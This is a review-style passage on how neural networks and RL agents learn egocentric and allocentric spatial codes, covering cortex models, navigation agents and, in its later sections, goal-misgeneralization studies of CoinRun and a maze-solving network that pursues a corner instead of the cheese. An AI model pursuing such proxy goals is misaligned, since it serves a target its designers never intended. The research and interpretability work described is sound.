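A network whose training does not favour grouping views can learn egocentric codes instead. Lian and others reported this in 2023 for a model of the retrosplenial cortex. Lian, LaChance and colleagues ran that model again alongside a new one in *Distinct cortical spatial representations learned along disparate visual pathways* (2024). A virtual rat ran for 30 minutes around a 1.2-metre square box with a white card on one wall. A camera with a field of view 150° wide and 90° high recorded 20 images per second. A model of the primary visual cortex extracted bar-like features from each image and passed them to 100 model neurons.

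These neurons learn to reconstruct their input. If x is the list of visual features, s the neurons' activity and A the table of connection weights, the reconstruction is As, and after each image the weights change by

ΔA = η(x − As)sᵀ

where η is the learning rate. Each active neuron thus shifts its weights towards whatever the reconstruction missed. A firing threshold and mutual inhibition keep most neurons silent at any moment, an arrangement called sparse coding.

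Of the 100 neurons, 90 became tuned to the egocentric bearing of the arena's boundaries, 64 to their distance and 62 to head direction, with 82 tuned to more than one of these. The learning rule may explain why tuning to bearing was the most common. It treats each image separately, so it cannot link the view of a wall ahead with the view of the same wall after a turn. But a plain black wall 20 centimetres to the left looks much the same at any of the three sides without a card, so one neuron can help to reconstruct all three views. The card makes some headings look different from others, which probably accounts for much of the head-direction tuning.

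The new model uses the same learning rule, but its input is the motion in the image rather than the image's static features. This imitates a pathway that reaches the postrhinal cortex through the superior colliculus, a midbrain area. In this model, 72 neurons were tuned to egocentric bearing, 25 to distance and 54 to head direction.

In a square box, some bearing-tuned neurons prefer four headings a quarter turn apart, as if they responded to individual walls. These neurons made up a larger share of bearing-tuned neurons in the retrosplenial model than in the postrhinal model (58% against 29%), as they did in the retrosplenial and postrhinal cortices of rats (53% against 7%). The models matched the rats less closely in the share of neurons that encoded at least one spatial variable, which was 93% and 84% in the models and 53% and 47% in the rats.

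### Predicting what comes next

Networks trained to make predictions can combine visual input with information about their movement. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units to predict its next observation from a partly masked version of the current one. The network also received two egocentric signals, its speed and how far it had just turned. After training, it had 307 units like place cells and 58 like grid cells. Across ten repetitions, the number of place-like units averaged about 299 and hardly varied, while the number of grid-like units averaged 30 with a standard deviation of 19.

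Both types of unit also appeared when the researchers gave the network its motion in world directions, or gave it no motion signal, so the frame of the motion input did not determine the result. The observations more likely did. They are synthetic signals that vary smoothly across the floor, not images seen from a particular angle. A network with such input doesn't have to recognise one place from different headings, so it is poor evidence about how the brain does so.

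The masking affected which codes developed. Place-like units help to fill in missing parts of an observation, and they appeared in nearly all of 1,000 training configurations. Grid-like units depended more on how the network was built. Their number fell from 58 to 3 when the researchers removed the rule that each unit must be either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, as most real neurons are.

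Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, used real photographs. Their recurrent network received a sequence of seven patches from one picture, chosen to imitate human eye movements. Before each jump to the next patch, it also received the jump's size and direction. It was trained only to keep the total input to its units small, which approximates saving energy. The best way to do this was to predict the next patch and cancel it.

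The jumps were relative to the current point of gaze, yet a linear probe could read the gaze position in picture coordinates from the hidden layers, explaining 91% of the variance in horizontal position and 93% in vertical position. The network had added up the jumps from its starting point at the centre of the picture. The authors call this code allocentric, and it is fixed to the picture, which never moves.

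The same architecture did not develop this code when trained to recognise objects, or when trained to give similar responses to patches from one photograph and different responses to patches from others. The second result makes sense because a signal for gaze position would make the responses to patches of the same photograph differ. Training a network to group views preserves whatever those views share, which is a location for views from one spot in a room but only the source photograph for these patches.

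### Place-like units in networks never trained on space

Luo, Mok and Love argue in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* that units resembling spatial cell types need no spatial explanation. They took several networks built to recognise objects in photographs, including the convolutional network VGG-16 and a vision transformer, and gave them images from 289 locations in a square area of a virtual laboratory, with 24 headings at each location. None of the networks had been trained on navigation, and some versions had random weights.

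The researchers first fitted linear probes to the activations from some of the locations and tested them on the others. When fitted on 30% of the locations, the probes estimated position, heading and distance to the nearest wall far better than chance. This also worked for the untrained networks.

They then applied the criteria that neuroscientists use to classify cells. In every layer they examined, many units qualified as place, head-direction or border cells, and most met more than one definition. If a room has a bright cupboard at its north end, for example, the cupboard fills more of the image as the agent approaches and disappears when the agent turns away. A unit that responds to bright rectangles will then have both a preferred location and a preferred heading.

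Finally, they removed the most place-like units, fitted a new probe for position to the rest, and did the same for the other two types. The errors hardly grew, and were about the same as after removing units at random. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original probes did more damage, although the remaining units still carried usable spatial information. They conclude that spatial cell types may arise in any sufficiently complex system and have no special role in it, and that the search for new types should end.

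eLife published comments from three reviewers with the paper. One found its case about cell types convincing, while the other two found the results interesting but thought the conclusion too strong. One of these two pointed out that only a small minority of units had a preferred place at *every* heading. The supposed head-direction units also responded more in some parts of the room than in others, and the border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from a particular angle. When a landmark moves, the preferred directions of real head-direction cells rotate together, including those that point away from the landmark, which would not happen in a collection of separate visual detectors.

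The same reviewer objected that reading out a position is not the same as navigating, and that the paper left out experiments in which altering place cells changed an animal's behaviour. The other critic noted that many spatial cells keep working in the dark, when a purely visual network has no input. Even the sympathetic reviewer asked about grid cells, which the analysis did not cover.

Luo, Mok and Love replied that their networks are a null model, not a model of the brain, and that any claim about a special cell type should have to beat this baseline. That demand is fair even if the networks don't reproduce every property of real cells. But the baseline supports the claim that such cells are "inevitable" much better than the claim that they are "superfluous". Because the researchers fitted a new probe after each removal, the test shows that spatial information was spread over many units,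 not that nothing depended on the removed units. The removals also couldn't have impaired a spatial task, because a recognition network doesn't perform one.

### What resemblance to brain cells can still show

The null model weakens any argument that rests on a few tuning maps or a count of units. This problem affects the evidence from place-like units in the scene-perception network, because the paper does not compare them with units in an untrained copy. It also affects the percentages from the retrosplenial model, where nearly all the neurons had some spatial tuning, as one might expect in any network that receives views of one small room.

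Tests on many different scenes are harder to pass by recognising landmarks alone. In the virtual laboratory, the probe learned from labelled images of a single room, where each piece of furniture indicates the agent's position. Frey and colleagues used hundreds of scenes, and the recognition network did little better than guessing. Nortmann and colleagues tested the network on new photographs, so the probe couldn't rely on familiar landmarks, and it could no longer read position from a network trained on recognition. A world-fixed code that carries over to new scenes is therefore evidence of more than rich visual input.

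Resemblance to the brain is also stronger evidence for a model when it extends to experiments the model was not built to reproduce. *Modeling place field activity with hierarchical slow feature analysis* (Schönfeld and Wiskott, 2015) simulated six rat studies in which experimenters had moved or removed landmarks, stretched the arena or looked for directional firing. Its slow-feature network reproduced the main findings only for experiments carried out in the light. When Wang and colleagues divided the arena into narrow corridors, the grid patterns in their trained network broke up, as grid patterns do in rodents. The two models of Lian and colleagues are also informative because they share a learning rule, yet their tuning differs in the same way as that of two brain areas. Running both models with random weights would show how much of that difference is already present in their inputs.

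Removing units from a network tests more directly whether they are superfluous. Nortmann and colleagues switched off the 22 units, out of 4,096, with the largest weights in their position probe, without retraining the network. Its energy use rose significantly, whereas switching off 22 random units made no notable difference. The damaged network stopped predicting the next patch and instead acted to cancel the current one again. The correlation between its predictions and the ideal pattern fell from 0.46 to 0.05.

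Two other studies gave similar results. *Brain-like border ownership signals support prediction of natural videos* examined a network trained to predict the next frame of videos from car-mounted cameras. Some of its units signalled which side of an edge belonged to the object in front, as certain neurons in the visual cortex do, and removing them raised the prediction error more than removing the same number of other units. In *Predictive pursuit emerges in high-dimensional recurrent neural networks*, networks learned to chase a moving target. They received velocities in world coordinates but developed units tuned to the target's egocentric position, and removing the most informative of these units impaired the chase disproportionately. Neither result shows that the corresponding neurons serve the same function in a brain. According to the pursuit study, experimenters cannot yet test this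 by silencing only the egocentric target cells in an animal.

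## Agents trained by reward to navigate

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng tested whether the code an agent learns depends on whether its actions are allocentric ("go north") or egocentric ("go forward"). They trained one small network design on two navigation tasks, each with two sets of actions. The room and the learning rule stayed the same, so differences between the learned codes should come from the task, the actions or both.

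### Two tasks and two sets of actions

Both tasks took place in a simulated square room, 2.75 metres wide, with coloured walls that served as landmarks. In the guidance task, the goal was an unmarked spot that never moved, so the agent had to locate it relative to the walls. In the aiming task, a red cylinder marked the goal, and both moved to a new random spot every ten trials. The agent started each trial at a random position and received a 48 × 12 pixel colour image covering 240° of its surroundings. It gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for every step.

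With compass actions, the agent could move one step in any of six world directions or turn on the spot to face one of them. With body-relative actions, it could step forward, turn 60° left or turn 60° right.

The network learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

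Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α was 0.001, and the discount γ = 0.99 made later rewards count slightly less. Three convolutional layers processed the image and fed a layer of 50 units, which fed one output unit per action. The network had no memory, so its estimates depended only on the current image.

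When the agent had both sets of actions, it came to use mostly compass actions for guidance and mostly body-relative ones for aiming. A likely reason for the second preference is that aiming is easier to learn with body-relative actions. "If the cylinder is on the left, turn left" works anywhere in the room, whereas a compass move towards the cylinder also requires the agent to work out which way is north. This explanation fits the results for agents restricted to one set of actions, which learned aiming much faster with body-relative actions but learned guidance about equally fast with either set. Saving steps cannot explain the preference, because a compass move never needs a turn first and so should be at least as quick in either task.

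### Which codes appeared in the four combinations

The researchers classified the 50 units by mapping each unit's activation over a 25 × 25 grid of positions, once for each of six headings. For aiming, they also kept the agent at the centre and moved the cylinder over the grid. They counted a unit as having a localised field if its activation exceeded 15% of its peak in less than half of the map.

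A unit counted as place-like if the centre of its field stayed within 5% of the room's width (about 14 centimetres) of the same spot at all headings. It counted as an egocentric vector unit if the centre always lay at the same distance and in the same direction relative to the agent's heading. Units that met neither rule could still have a localised field that changed with heading, or respond only to certain views.

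| Task | Actions | What the best action depends on | Units that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | compass | the agent's place | many place-like units |
| Guidance | body-relative | the agent's place and heading | no place-like units; egocentric vector units did not persist |
| Aiming | compass | the cylinder's world direction | few place-like units; far fewer egocentric vector units than with body-relative actions |
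| Aiming | body-relative | the cylinder's egocentric bearing | mostly egocentric vector units |

The code depends on the combination of task and actions. The task alone does not determine it, because the two guidance rows differ, and neither do the actions alone, because the two compass rows also differ.

The third column suggests why. The 50 units feed directly into the outputs, so they should represent whatever determines the actions' values. Suppose the unmarked goal is one step east of the agent. With compass actions, "move east" reaches it in one action at any heading, so the network can ignore heading. With body-relative actions, an agent facing east also needs one action, but an agent facing west needs three turns and a step. The value of "forward" then depends on heading as well as place, so a unit that responds to a place regardless of heading is less useful.

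Vijayabaskaran and Cheng give this explanation only for guidance with compass actions, but it extends to the other rows. For aiming with compass actions, it implies that the most useful unit would respond when the cylinder is at a set distance in a set world direction, as an object-vector cell does. Their classification has no separate category for such units, so the small number of place-like and egocentric units in that row does not show that the network lacked a clear code.

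The same caution applies to their conclusion that egocentric codes arose in all four combinations while allocentric codes needed both guidance and compass actions. Many of the units taken as evidence for egocentric codes responded to particular views or had fields that changed with heading, but a unit that responds to one place at one heading could be either egocentric or allocentric.

The place-like units are harder to dismiss as a product of rich visual input alone. Visual input might be enough to produce such units, since Luo, Mok and Love had found units that resemble place cells in networks trained only to recognise objects. But here the network received images of the same room in both versions of guidance, and place-like units appeared in only one. They also emerged slowly during training, later than the egocentric units.

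### Unseen starts and goals

Since agents could learn guidance with either set of actions, the researchers tested which solution worked better in new situations. For guidance, they trained agents from 80% of the possible starting positions and tested them from the other 20%. For aiming, they held back 20% of the possible goal positions for testing.

In the guidance task, agents with body-relative actions did worse from starting positions not used in training, and their disadvantage grew as the room was enlarged from 2.75 to 4 and then 5.5 metres. Learning during training hardly differed between room sizes, so testing only from familiar positions would have missed the problem. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng suggest that these agents memorised a sequence of actions for particular views.

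Aiming gave the opposite result. Agents with compass actions did worse on unseen goals, and much worse when the researchers removed the walls and then the local lights. Agents with body-relative actions did better with fewer landmarks, perhaps because the cylinder was then easier to pick out. The compass agents' failure is partly due to the test itself, because with almost nothing in the image to indicate north, no network could reliably tell which compass move leads to the cylinder.

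These tests compared whole agents that differed in both their actions and their codes, so they can't show that place-like units caused the better performance in guidance. Dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step and pushes a network towards more general solutions, provides some further evidence. Higher dropout rates produced more place-like units in guidance, up to 50%, above which learning became unstable. Dropout did not increase the number of egocentric vector units in aiming, which was already high without it.

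### Disrupting the units

The researchers injected random noise into trained networks, either into one unit at a time or into all units of one type, and measured how often the agent still reached the goal. In the guidance task with compass actions, noise in place-like units did the most harm. In the aiming task, noise in any single unit severely impaired navigation, whatever the unit's type, so the egocentric vector units were necessary, but no more so than the other units.

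Part of that fragility may come from how the noise was scaled. It was proportional to the highest activation in the whole layer, so a weakly active unit could receive noise much larger than its own signal. The network may then have failed because of a false signal rather than the loss of a useful one.

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026), in *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, again disrupted different unit types, this time in a new guidance agent and controlling for the number of units. Place-like units were again the most important. The new agent used compass actions and received a goal vector as well as images. This vector contained the distance to the goal, the goal's direction relative to a fixed reference direction, and the agent's heading.

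To test what the place-like units were anchored to, the researchers rotated the goal vector so that it pointed away from the true goal. When the agent had only this vector, the units' preferred places rotated around the goal by almost exactly the same angle. When the agent could also see the room, many of the preferred places rotated much less, and some did not move.

If the goal never moves during training, a unit that seems to encode "two metres from the west wall" may instead encode "one metre west of the goal", since both describe the same position. The agent may also have learned a fixed location as its goal. Both codes have axes fixed to the world, but the first has its origin at the wall and the second at the goal.

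### How far the result generalises

The main limitation is that no body can act directly in compass directions. Muscles and wheels move relative to the body, so something has to convert "go north" into a turn and a step. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng acknowledge this and describe their agent's outputs as high-level decisions for another system to carry out. In the version with both sets of actions, they also gave the agent four copies of each of the three body-relative actions, to match the twelve compass actions. This makes the comparison of learning fair, but it lets the agent choose compass moves directly, whereas a real animal would first have to compute its heading.

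The agent learned guidance with body-relative actions alone and without any place-like units, yet rats have many place cells. The hippocampus may serve a stage of planning that works in world directions. Alternatively, place cells may arise from demands that this task lacks, such as remembering places out of sight or reaching many different goals from the same map.

The study also examined a single layer of 50 units directly before the output, where the choice of actions should have the most influence. A deeper network could hold an allocentric code in an earlier layer and convert it before acting. The 240° view also made memory unnecessary. In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, agents that could see only part of their surroundings learned egocentric and allocentric tasks with recurrent circuitry, but not with purely feedforward networks.

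### Early decoding from a street-navigation agent

Several years earlier, Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues at DeepMind had looked for both frames in a much larger agent. In *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018), they trained agents to travel through London, Paris and New York using Google Street View photographs. The agent had a 60° field of view, and it could move forward or turn left or right by 22.5° or 67.5°. It earned a reward for getting within 100 metres of its destination.

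The network received the destination in an allocentric form, as a list of weights for fixed landmarks, with the largest weights for those nearest the goal. This list did not change as the agent moved. One recurrent module, specific to the city, combined the list with the images and passed a compressed signal to a second module, which chose the actions without receiving the destination directly. The researchers hoped that the first module would convert absolute positions into relative directions.

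To check, they trained decoders on the 256 units of the city module. The decoders could recover the positions of the agent and the goal on the city map, although the estimates of the agent's position were noisy. The average error for the goal's egocentric direction was about 60°. Errors can range from 0° to 180°, so random guesses would be off by 90° on average. The module therefore carried some information about the goal's egocentric direction, but not much.

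These decoders had a hidden layer of 128 units, so they could compute more than weighted sums. They could have done part of the conversion to an egocentric direction themselves, using the agent's position, its heading and the goal's position. The heading was probably available, because the researchers had trained the module to predict it as an extra task. The decoding is therefore weak evidence that the module had made the conversion. It also doesn't show whether a clearer direction signal existed closer to the output.

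The transfer experiments are more informative about that later stage. The researchers trained an agent on four regions of Manhattan, froze the visual layers and the action module, and trained only a new city module for a fifth region. The agent did about as well there as one trained on all five regions together. The frozen action module could not have learned the new region's coordinates, so the signal it received must have had a meaning that carried over between regions. That signal could have been an egocentric goal direction or a simpler instruction such as "turn left here".

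### Maps in agents without vision

By 2023, researchers could decode much more spatial detail from an agent's memory. Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents that reached their goals in 95% of trials in unfamiliar simulated houses. Their paths were about 63% as efficient as the shortest routes. Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance improved with memory length up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel.

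The simulator added up the agent's movements and gave the network the agent's position and heading relative to the starting pose. The network therefore did not have to learn path integration, but still had to remember where the walls were.

The researchers tested for a map by training a separate network, a decoder, to predict from the agent's final memory which parts of the floor near its path were free of obstacles. They scored each prediction by dividing the area it shared with the true map by the area covered by either. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network moved along the same path. The decoder often predicted a second, parallel wall where an agent had followed one side of a corridor.

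The researchers call these maps allocentric, but their description of the decoder does not specify the maps' origin or orientation. Axes tied to the starting pose would be easiest to recover, since the agent received its position along those axes. A blind agent in a new house also cannot directly tell how the building is oriented on its floor plan. But the decoder had several nonlinear layers and could have rotated the map itself, so the result shows that the memory contained the layout but does not show which frame the memory used.

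The frame is clearer in another test, in which a decoder predicted the agent's earlier positions relative to its current one, along axes fixed by its starting pose. The origin therefore moved with the agent, but the axes did not turn with it. For positions 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for a decoder given the memory from an unrelated trial.

A frame tied to the starting pose counts as allocentric within a trial but not across trials. If the agent starts its next trial in a different room of the same house, the kitchen door gets new coordinates, and the agent must convert anything it stored in the old coordinates before reusing it. A rat that measures its heading from the direction in which it entered an arena has the same limitation until it recognises a landmark.

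Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in a single house, with coordinates fixed to the building. These agents took almost perfect paths in that house but failed every trial in a new one. House-fixed coordinates allowed them to memorise routes, but the experiment changed both the number of houses and the reference frame, so it does not show how much each contributed to the results.

The best evidence that the blind agents stored more than a route comes from transferring their memories to other agents. After an agent reached its goal, the researchers copied its final memory into a second agent, trained to use such memories, and gave it the same journey. The second agent's paths were 85% as efficient as the shortest route, compared with 63% for the first agent's. It did equally well travelling from the goal back to the start. A stored list of turns would have reproduced the first agent's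 detours and been little help on the return journey. Memory from an untrained network helped the second agent no more than an empty memory did.

The researchers repeated the map test on agents with better senses, provided by a depth camera, and found no conclusive evidence of a map. They suspect that vision allows simpler ways to navigate, so these agents have less need to build a map.

### Newer probes of navigating agents

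Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues tested for the two frames separately in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025). Their agent foraged in a world of 96 × 96 squares and could see a 9 × 11 window around itself. It earned rewards for keeping its health, food, water and energy high. A linear decoder could read the agent's position relative to its starting point from the 512 recurrent units, including positions up to 50–100 steps in the past or future. A decoder for egocentric coordinates did no better than chance.

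Reward did not produce this apparent preference for an allocentric code. The researchers had also trained the network to predict its position relative to the starting point, the same variable they later decoded. When they removed this extra training, decoding fell to chance. Performance also fell in large arenas, though not in small ones, so an explicit position signal seems useful in large arenas even if the agent does not develop one from reward alone.

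The failure to decode egocentric coordinates is also inconclusive, because a linear decoder cannot rotate a position by the agent's heading. The decoder could therefore fail even if the network represented both position and heading.

An agent can even act on a direction that a linear probe cannot recover. *LCLA* (2026) describes a navigation network that learns to reproduce the internal state of a teacher with access to the exact geometry. A linear probe could recover the goal's relative position perfectly from the teacher's state, but could recover almost nothing from the learned state. Yet when given each state in turn, the same action module steered in the same direction 84.3% of the time.

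In other agents, the architecture largely determines the frame. The agent studied in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a memory arranged as a grid. Probes of one position in this memory could predict the agent's approach to the corresponding place, but predicting the direction of approach also required the neighbouring positions. The agent's plans are in the coordinates of the grid, which its designers supplied.

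### Combining egocentric and allocentric successor representations

An agent does not have to settle on one frame. Shani and Dayan (2026), in *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, built an agent that learns in both and adds the results. Each half uses a successor representation, which records how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less:

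M(s, a, s′) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × [1 if the agent is in s′ at time t, otherwise 0]

The sum starts at t = 0, when the agent is in state s and takes action a. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor from square A to B to C, where the trial ends, and γ is 0.9. From A, the entries for A, B and C are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. If C holds a reward of 10, A is worth 8.1. If the reward moves to B and the agent keeps taking the same path, A is worth 9. The agent can calculate this without relearning where its steps lead.

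The agent moved through a 20 × 20 grid with U-shaped barriers that could trap it. The barriers and the reward changed position every 1,000 trials. The allocentric half represented a state as a position on the grid. The egocentric half represented it as the view of the few squares ahead and to the sides, excluding anything hidden behind a barrier. The value of an action was a weighted sum of the entries from both halves. A built-in conversion between frames used the agent's heading to translate "north" into a turn or a step forward.

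After training, the allocentric half assigned higher values to squares nearer the reward, and the barriers had little effect on these values. The egocentric half assigned lower values to headings that led into a wall or barrier. When the layout changed, the allocentric half had to learn the reward's new location. The egocentric half needed little adjustment because a barrier straight ahead still looked the same.

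The combined agent found efficient routes sooner after each change of layout than an agent with only the allocentric half, and it spent less time stuck in barriers. These results are averages over 30 series of layouts. The allocentric agent kept avoiding empty squares where barriers had stood. The combined agent's advantage depended on how much local structure the layouts shared, and it shrank as the researchers extended the egocentric view from three squares to five. A longer view contains more detail, so fewer places look alike and less experience carries over.

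The gain depended on predicting future views. An agent that learned values directly from its current egocentric view, alongside the allocentric half, hardly did better than the purely allocentric one. Shani and Dayan also ran an agent with only the egocentric half, but they put its results in a supplementary plot and do not discuss them, so the gain they document is over the allocentric half alone. An egocentric agent should struggle for a different reason. Two identical barriers at opposite ends of the grid give it the same view, even if only one is near the reward.

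The comparison somewhat favours the combined agent. The researchers initialised its allocentric half with random walks in an empty grid, but its egocentric half with random walks among barriers, averaged over all the layouts in the task. The egocentric half therefore encoded some effects of barriers before training began. This may explain part of the combined agent's early advantage, but probably not why the allocentric agent kept avoiding barriers that were no longer there.

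Engineers now build the same division into much larger systems. *Allocentric Memory, Egocentric Acting* (2026) describes a drone that stores what it has seen in world coordinates and plans its movements in coordinates centred on itself. In tests on 2,697 flights over unfamiliar areas, adding features from a navigation map to the drone's memory brought its final position 148.5 metres closer to the target on average. Adding explicit world coordinates to a memory that already had the map features and a learned position code brought it only another 4.6 metres closer and did not significantly raise the success rate.

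## Location-based proxy goals and the frame in which agents represent goals

An agent rewarded for reaching a coin might learn to look for the coin, to go to the place where coins have been, or to head in the direction where coins have been. If the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, all three goals earn the same reward, so the rewards don't determine which one the agent learns. Defining a place as the goal requires a reference frame with an origin and axes, while defining a direction such as "right" requires only the axes. Looking for the coin is the same goal wherever the coin is, although the agent must still locate the coin in some frame to reach it.

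In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested which of these goals agents learn. Their term "goal misgeneralization" refers to cases where an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy goal, which fits the training rewards but differs from the intended goal in other situations. They distinguish directional proxies, such as "move right", from location proxies, such as "go to the upper right corner".

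### CoinRun and the corner maze

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The network received only the current image and had no memory. When the researchers then placed the coin randomly, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. The coin had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have if it had been invisible.

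The second experiment used a maze seen from above, in which a mouse looks for cheese. During training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse went to the upper right corner anyway.

They also trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a square region in that corner, and varied the region's width from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with wider regions were better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze. But until the region was quite large, agents still used location as a proxy, even though the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour proxies that rely on simpler features than the intended goal or provide feedback more often.

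### Different proxies in the actor and the critic

An agent that runs to the end of every CoinRun level could have the goal of moving right or of reaching the end wall. To test which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. An agent whose goal was the wall would have stopped there or come back.

These agents learned by an actor-critic method. The actor chooses the actions, and the critic estimates future reward, which guides the actor's training. In the permeable-wall test, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had been during training. In a comparison of 950 images, the critic's estimates were also much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The actor had therefore learned a directional proxy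 while the critic had learned what the researchers class as a location proxy, although the two shared image-processing layers.

Both labels are uncertain. The critic may have learned to recognise a tall wall, which would make its proxy an object rather than a place. Putting a similar wall halfway along the level would test this. The actor's "right" is ambiguous because a character that runs from left to right is usually also moving forward. A mirror-image level, with the start on the right, would show whether the agent prefers a screen direction or the direction it is already facing.

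Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing any goal. It compares how well an agent's path fits a goal-seeking model and a fixed rule for reacting to nearby squares. They tried it on constructed paths in a 20 × 20 grid. Paths that led to the goal's old position after the goal had moved were about eight million times as likely under the goal-seeking model as under the fixed rule. But all the candidate goals were single squares, so the test could describe an agent that always moves right only as seeking some square on the right.

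### How the maze network locates the cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of these maze agents. During training, the cheese could appear anywhere in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the upper right. The network has 15 convolutional layers and receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze. The mouse starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right on the screen, or stay still.

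This agent did not simply ignore the cheese. The researchers collected 5,239 new mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances together predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy:

- the straight line from the cheese to the upper right corner
- the straight line from the dividing square to the cheese
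- the number of steps from the dividing square to the cheese

Cheese nearer the corner attracted the mouse more. Leaving out this distance reduced the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other distances hardly changed it. Still, cheese that was closer in a straight line attracted the mouse more even when the number of steps was the same. An agent that chose only by route length would not behave this way, so the network's choice seems to depend partly on distances in the image.

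Each channel of a convolutional layer is a grid of activations laid over the image. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations. The researchers looked at these channels and found 11 that were active at the position of the cheese. To test whether the mouse's behaviour depended on them, the researchers replaced the activations in these 11 channels with those from another maze and checked the most likely action at the dividing square. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different position in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same position. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's position.

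The difference was smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese positions were unrelated and by 0.88% when they matched. Swapping 11 other randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.5–0.6%. This average can hide large changes at the few squares where the routes divide, but Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is weaker than they would expect if the channels encoded only the cheese's position.

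They then set a single activation out of 32,768, at one point in channel 55, to a high value. This often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. The method worked less well for targets far from the route to the upper right corner. To measure how well it worked, the researchers removed the cheese and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step along the direct route to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. If every step had these probabilities, the mouse would follow a ten-step route without deviating 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of locating the cheese.

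This intervention also shows that the channel's code is screen-fixed. The researchers kept the same activation high while the mouse moved. If the channel encoded the cheese's position relative to the mouse, the target would have moved with the mouse, but the mouse went to a fixed place. The convolutional architecture makes such a code likely, but the edit shows that the mouse's behaviour depends on it.

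Another intervention supports the same conclusion. The researchers ran the network on a maze with and without cheese and took the difference in activations, which they call the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had no effect on cheese-seeking.

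### From a position to a direction

The network must eventually turn the cheese's position into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined how the same network does this, using two mazes that differed by one wall. The path to the cheese led up in one maze and right in the other. The test also included rotated copies of both mazes.

In the last convolutional layer, the total activity of channel 121 was about 36 when the path to the cheese led up the screen, and at most 10.4 otherwise. The channel therefore responds to a direction fixed to the screen, and its high activations occur only around the mouse's position. The network thus converts the cheese's position in the image into a direction from the mouse, along the screen's axes. This resembles the subtraction x − p without the rotation by heading, although the network must also account for the walls.

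The same channel helps explain the proxy goal. The next test used only cases where channel 121 was strongly active, at squares where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

| Position of the cheese | "Up" led to the cheese | "Up" led to the corner | Mouse went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 99.5% | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Outside it | 39.1% | 60.9% | 95.1% |

The later layers seem to treat the signal as "go up" in both cases, but outside the training region it more often indicates the way to the corner. Channel 73 behaves almost identically for "right". In 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese at the lower right, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%.

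These results rule out the simplest directional proxy, a habit of moving up and right. That would trap the mouse in dead ends, but the mouse finds routes to the corner through unfamiliar mazes. If its goal is directional, it must be something like "get as far up and to the right as possible", which still requires planning a route.

Mini and colleagues also tried to control the attraction to the corner directly. They opened a path to the top-right corner of a maze and took the difference between the network's activations with and without that path. Adding this "top-right vector" to the activations in 100 mazes made the mouse more likely to step towards the corner. In one maze, the unmodified mouse stopped short of the corner, while the modified one reached it. But subtracting the vector did not make the mouse less likely to head for the corner.

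The researchers suggest that the network tracks a "priority" for going to the corner and that the vector raises this priority. But if the vector controlled a single adjustable priority, subtracting the vector should have lowered it. The vector may instead represent an open path at the upper right, in which case subtracting it would do little in a maze without such a path. Under either explanation, the goal could be a place or a direction.

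### Telling "that corner" from "up and to the right"

The layout of the task makes these goals hard to separate. The network receives a fixed overhead image of the whole maze, so screen-fixed and world-fixed directions are the same. The mouse also moves in screen directions, so its movements don't depend on its heading. An agent with a first-person view and body-relative actions, like some trained on the guidance task, would need information about its heading to pursue either goal.

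The mouse's goal could be at least three things: a fixed spot in the image, a spot fixed to the maze, or the furthest point up and to the right. In an ordinary upright maze, all three lead to the same square. The table shows where each would lead in three tests that could distinguish them.

| Test | Fixed spot in the image | Spot fixed to the maze | As far up and right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
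| Turn the maze 90° clockwise | upper right of the image | lower right, where the old corner now is | upper right of the image |
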